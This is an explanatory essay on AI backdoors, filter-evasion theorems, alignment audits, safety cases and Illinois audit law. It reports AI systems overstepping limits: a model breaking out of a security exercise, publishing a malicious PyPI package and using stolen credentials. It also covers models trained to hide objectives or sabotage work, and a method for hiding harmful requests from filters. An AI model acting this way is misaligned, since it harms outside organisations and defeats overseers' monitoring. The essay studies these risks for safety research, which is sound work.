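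Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. A hard rule multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Under this rule, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many training examples without learning the rule.

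The theorem gives the defender labelled examples of triggers, but an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has none. Kaneko also tried a method that searches the model itself for likely triggers. When a rule required three to eight particular strings to appear together, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search also began with the exact sentence the backdoor made the model print, which a real auditor would rarely know.

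### Filters that are weaker than the model

A company that doesn't trust a model can filter prompts before they reach it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model must either let harmful prompts through or reject innocent ones as well.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver squares a number t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, if n = 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and leave a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by dividing 1,024 by 6 × 10 and using the remainder,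 4, as the exponent, which gives 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a large t, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

The attack hides a harmful request in a prompt that looks innocent.

1. The attacker encrypts the request so that the puzzle's solution unlocks it. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker supplies the bits from step 1 instead, and the resulting prompt reads like any other.
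3. The target model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
4. The filter may also recover the bits, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look random.

This requires a large variety of innocent prompts and a target model built to carry out step 3. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may seem contrived. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds small experiments in which simple encodings helped harmful prompts get past existing filters. The experiments illustrate the imbalance in resources but don't test the theorem, because a filter could learn to decode a simple cipher.

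The target model answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter that recognises harmful text could still block the answer. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters. For any language model M whose outputs vary enough, they construct a model M′ whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from M's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The outputs of M′ count as harmful under a measure constructed together with M′. Computing this measure requires solving a puzzle hidden in the text, which may take exponential time. They interpret the measure as the eventual effect of an output on the world.

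### Does the completeness objection succeed?

Villa and colleagues require a system to be complete, meaning that it gives acceptable results when nobody attacks it. They object that M′ violates this requirement because it and its harm measure communicate through a covert channel. M′ produces harmful outputs even without an outside attacker, so it does not refute their theorem about pairing a generator with a filter, which assumes a complete generator.

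It doesn't refute Ball and colleagues, who assume that the model is untrusted. Requiring completeness amounts to requiring that the model was trustworthy before anyone added the filter. A buyer couldn't check this, because an efficient test that M passes and M′ fails would itself be a filter that tells them apart.

A stronger reason for caution is that the harm measure is constructed to fit the model, whereas users usually have a particular harm in mind. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if a program can recognise that harm. The gate that blocks e-mail to unapproved addresses is one example. Many other harms are hard to recognise, but the theorem doesn't show that they resemble the constructed measure. The closest realistic case may be a model that hides messages in harmless-looking text for an accomplice who has the key.

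Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't achieve safety, and that auditing bodies should have access to weights. This recommendation is sensible, because an auditor who reads the weights of a model like theirs might find the part that solves puzzles. But Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, had already helped show in a 2022 paper that weight access is not always enough.

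### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

The bank can also try to prevent backdoors by controlling the training. If it chooses the algorithm and the data, the company can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran that algorithm on that data. The proof also has to cover the random numbers used in training, or the company could still plant the cosine backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply these numbers, that the company prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them jointly. The last option is safe if at least one server is honest.

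Proving that a model was trained honestly takes considerably more work than training it. The proof also offers little protection to a bank that hired the company for its expertise, because the company then chooses the training algorithm. Nor does the proof remove any poison from the training data.

Another approach is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

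Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method builds on an older way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of error to about 1%.

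A backdoor is harder to correct because the attacker chooses which inputs the model gets wrong. If the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, the user can overcome this difficulty as follows.

1. Pick two random points on a straight line with the input of interest. The method chooses them so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input.
2. Ask the model for its answers at those two points.
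3. Extend the straight line through the two answers to the input of interest.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The user never relies on the model's answer to the suspicious input, so that answer can be wrong. The model does have to be right on most ordinary inputs, which the user can verify by testing. It must be more accurate as the number of variables grows, although the number of questions doesn't increase. With 100 variables, the basic version needs a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs to produce an answer accurate to within 1 unit.

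Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The user has to assume that the correct answers have one of these forms, and the proofs don't extend to language models, whose task has no such simple form.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different game, in which the trigger is random and the defender must recognise it when it appears as an input. For a defender with limited computing power, this is easier than learning the model's function from examples, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Under the paper's cryptographic assumptions, therefore, no efficient defence can work for every large network.

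### What a buyer can still learn from an audit

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that filtered systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe". This claim goes further than the theorems of Ball and colleagues, which show that some models defeat every efficient filter of a certain kind, but not that ChatGPT is one of those models. Likewise, the 2022 results rule out an efficient auditor that catches every backdoor, but an auditor may still catch most of the backdoors people actually plant.

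These theorems don't indicate how common undetectable backdoors are. Efficient audits of finished models can't measure this either, because they would miss such backdoors. That auditors haven't found one is therefore no evidence that they are rare.

A clean report can still reduce a buyer's overall risk. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an 8% chance that a model has an ordinary backdoor and a 2% chance that it has an undetectable one. The auditor finds three-quarters of ordinary backdoors and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of an ordinary backdoor falls to about 2.1%, while the chance of an undetectable one rises slightly, also to about 2.1%. The total risk falls from 10% to about 4.3%. Better auditors with the same access could further reduce the risk from ordinary backdoors. To reduce the risk from undetectable ones, the buyer needs evidence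 about who trained the model and how, or a defense that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor.

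## AI auditors judging whether a model is aligned

Roughly, a model is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend without causing harm. Nobody has turned this into a predicate that a program can check, whereas a backdoor has a precise definition even when no efficient auditor can find it. Companies still audit their models for alignment, and increasingly use other models to do so. To learn how good these auditors are, researchers plant a flaw in a model and test whether the auditors can find it without being told what it is.

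### Four teams and a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret objective, then challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's team planted it.

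1. The team invented an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The team trained the model on documents about this paper.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

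According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed despite extensive efforts. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two they needed. One method that worked was to make the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant.

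Marks told VentureBeat that a developer might one day give a new model to the people best at finding hidden goals, and "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". This is heuristic assurance, and its strength depends on how often those people find a hidden goal when there is one. Four teams examining one model can't establish that rate.

### Agents in place of the teams

People can play this game only once with a given model, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents.

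- The investigator played Marks's game and won 13% of the time on its own, often because it fixated on an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and the system combined their findings, it won 42% of the time.
- The evaluation agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.
- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review many transcripts to pick them out.

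Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game that it used as the test, so 42% may be too high.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one more effective than the other. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another AI model judged that one of them was right.

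With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which made the target continue varied text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%. Tools for examining the target's internal workings generally helped less. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the target reported faults it didn't have and the auditor investigated them.

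The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure completeness, which here would be how often the auditor passes a model without one. An auditor that reported flattery in every model would be correct about the models in which flattery was planted.

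Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two sound models with three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It had produced incriminating conversations with the other two but overlooked them when it summarised thousands of transcripts.

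The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. The audit succeeded in all three cases, but at 95% confidence it could still miss up to 63% of such saboteurs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined Marks's model with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model turns a list of internal values into a short description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to capture much of what the values encode. Agents with this tool could identify the planted objective without seeing any training data, which earlier agents had not reliably managed. The descriptions often contain false details, so auditors have to look for recurring themes.

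### The answer key and its limits

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what an auditor should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. If auditors find three problems in an ordinary model, researchers can't calculate a detection rate because they don't know how many problems the model has.

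The detection rate measured on planted flaws applies to flaws like them, and real flaws may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the brief extra training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model, whereas a tendency that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Marks's model was also trained on text describing its own objective, and the translation tool's output sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. A flaw that arises by accident has no such description in the training data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that results from interpretability tools depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the flawed model.

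Some real flaws may be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the translation tool to find faulty training data. This was a success, although anyone who saw the answers could tell that something was wrong.

How much a clean report lowers the estimated risk depends on how easy hidden objectives are to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden objective, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. On AuditBench's easiest group of models, the best tool found 86.6% of planted behaviours. If real objectives are as easy to find, a clean report lowers the risk from 10% to 1.5%. If they resemble those in the hardest group, where the detection rate was 22.2%, the risk falls only to 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues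 say they don't know which group best represents future models.

### What a formal claim would have to settle

A developer might want to go further and claim that no attacker within stated limits can make a model act harmfully or dishonestly. This claim needs a predicate for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and both terms depend on judgement. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so a judge would have to decide whether a model that supplies one has caused harm. Some users would want one of the behaviours that AuditBench calls "concerning", which is to care strongly about animals and withhold information that might help someone hurt them. Dishonesty is also hard to judge because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly.

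The attacker's resources are open-ended too. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that attacks on image classifiers were an easier problem to study than attacks on language models. In the standard version of the image problem, the attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount and won if the classifier gave the wrong label. Even with such precise rules, a decade of work produced little progress. An attacker of a language model can write any text at all, and somebody has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may also produce little progress. Their argument is a good reason to settle the rules before trying to prove anything, though it doesn't show that a formal claim is impossible.

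A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 16 evaluations. In one, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translation tool described the model as treating the situation as a "constructed scenario". The researchers examined 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one point showed such a sign. They counted 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion.

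Nobody can check these readings against what the model really believed, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, as it should if the tool works. They don't treat the figures as probabilities.

If n attempts to make a model misbehave all fail, the success rate of such attempts is usually taken to be at most about 3/n. This limit doesn't carry over to real use if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even after thousands of failed attempts.

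Finally, a formal claim has to specify the setting where the model will run. A developer can't foresee every setting customers will create, and may not even know the setting of its own tests.

### Tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

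In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude mistook real targets for part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, and the model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, which suggests that honesty will be hard to define formally.

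Anthropic's auditors had seen no sign of misalignment this severe before release because they had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When the researchers built a simulated one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

Even the 82% is hard to interpret, because the auditing agent tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in real use. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Recognising the test may have made them behave worse, so an auditor can't assume that test recognition always makes a model look safer than it is.

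The incident also differs from a planted flaw because there is no answer key for its cause. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. It now thinks it made a mistake by leaving certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up. At the time, alignment evaluations showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs.

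An AI monitor that reviews transcripts would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident as well. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept describing the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Liu and Gao's code auditors made much the same mistake when they accepted false assurances. Other monitors did better, and Anthropic reports that its new ones, which stop a model as it acts, reliably catch such behaviour.

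Anthropic calls it "an unsolved problem" to build evaluations that reliably reveal every failure before release.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI should aim for more than evaluations and give each system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

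These parts correspond closely to the parts of a security definition. The specification supplies the predicate, the world model supplies the setting and what can happen in it, and the verifier supplies the bound. The world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can deliberately allow more than could really happen, so that a proof still covers what does. The gate for an e-mail agent works this way, because its bound holds whatever the language model does.

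Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

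He thinks the threats people worry about most are even harder to model. He argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of a real body to start from. Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees about the biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying it would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

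Defenders of the programme reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than they make. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can include probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating a body.

The commenter has a good point, because a program can compare a DNA sequence with a list. But the guarantee then covers only the sequences on the list, and a dangerous new virus would pass. The disagreement is largely about whether enough of these narrow guarantees would amount to safety. Dickson seems right that they would not cover everything people fear from a powerful model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. The claim that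 a model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon is similarly hard to specify, and for both harms the world model would have to include people.

### Safety cases and attacker hours

Developers can still state their assumptions when they have no proof. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Treutlein and colleagues wanted to test one step of such an argument. Anthropic had published a report which concluded that its current models were unlikely to sabotage its work, and which cited the company's audits as evidence. In outline, that part of the argument is:

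1. A model that overtly sabotages Anthropic's work in real use would also do so in some of the audit's simulated tasks.
2. The auditors would notice.
3. The auditors found no sabotage.
4. The model is therefore probably not an overt saboteur.

The experiment supports the second step, although with only three saboteurs. It also supports the first step for those three models, but a model that recognises audits might behave well in them and sabotage real work. The argument is not backed by a reduction, so people have to judge how likely each step is to hold. Unlike the bare statement "our audit found no sabotage", though, it gives critics specific claims to test. For example, measuring how often a model recognises these audits would provide evidence about the first step.

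A developer can also report how many hours testers spent attacking without success. If testers find working attacks at a constant average rate, the 3/n rule applies to hours as well as attempts. After 3,000 hours without a successful attack, the developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that such testers need at least 1,000 hours per successful attack on average. Like a claim in concrete security, this one measures the effort an attacker needs.

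This claim is much more fragile, though. Attackers improve with practice, so the rate may not stay constant. If one of them publishes a working attack, the next person may need only a few minutes. A thousand AI agents working in parallel can also put in a thousand hours of effort in about an hour. The claim is useful only if it specifies who the testers were, which tools and access they had, and which result would have counted as a success. Defining success again requires a predicate, but it can be narrow, such as whether the model revealed a particular password.

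### What Illinois will require

An Illinois law will require some AI developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. They must retain an independent third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later. A first violation of the act can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

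The act requires an "independent audit of compliance", as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). Each large developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* reports that auditors must evaluate whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must appear within 30 days, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

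This is closer to a SOC 2 report than to the alignment audits described above. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is aligned or bound what an attacker could do. The developer also writes the framework and hires the auditor, but the rule on financial interests and the publication of results should make a sham audit harder than it was for Delve's customers.

An audit's result will depend largely on what auditors treat as a material gap. If they read the term narrowly, a developer that kept its promise to test its models before release would pass, even if the tests left out the situation in which a model later misbehaved. An auditor using a broader reading could report the missing test.
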